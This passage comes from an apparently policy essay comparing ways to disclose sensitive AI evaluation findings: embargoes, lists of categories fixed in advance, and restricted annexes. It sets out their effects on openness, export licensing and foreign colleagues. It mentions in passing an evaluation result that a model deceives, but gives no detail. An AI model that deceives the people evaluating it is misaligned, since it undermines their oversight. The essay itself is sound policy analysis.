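The third compromise, a temporary embargo, comes from software security. A researcher tells the maker about a flaw and publishes after a set period, often 90 days, whether or not there is a fix. This works well for the hospital attacks but badly for the deception result, because the public could be kept from learning of it while the developer decided whether to release the model. An embargo is also hard to apply to the encryption weaknesses, which have no quick fix.

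Temporary measures also tend to last longer than planned. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments like Fouchier's, but it lasted until January 2013. An embargo therefore needs an end date that only the evaluator can extend.

The three compromises have different costs:

| Proposal | Openness | Foreign participation | The exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories fixed in advance | Small loss if the list is narrow | Foreign colleagues may need licences for listed technology that someone else can block | Survives if the list is only advice; ends for results that someone else can block |
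| Public report with a restricted annex | Outsiders can't repeat the withheld tests | Partners abroad may see only the public report | Can cover the report, but not technology withheld in the annex |
| Embargo with a final date | The public has to wait | Foreign colleagues may need licences for listed technology during a binding embargo | Survives a short voluntary delay; ends during a binding embargo and returns afterwards |

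Evaluators can reduce the burden on foreign colleagues by planning ahead. Orr, the BIS biologist, advised laboratories to consider before a project begins whether it might move from publishable research into controlled technology, and whether foreign staff would then need licences. If the evaluator expects to find attacks that she may have to keep secret, she should check which rules apply to her Canadian colleague before the first test.

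Governments could also decide access person by person. According to Castro, the NSA is considering whether to push for security clearances for some cryptography research, which would shut out nearly all foreign citizens. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) propose that AI companies vet people according to the risk each one poses, so that the companies can keep hiring from abroad. The Canadian would probably pass such a check, but he would still need a licence to see a withheld annex that explained a new method of producing a listed virus.
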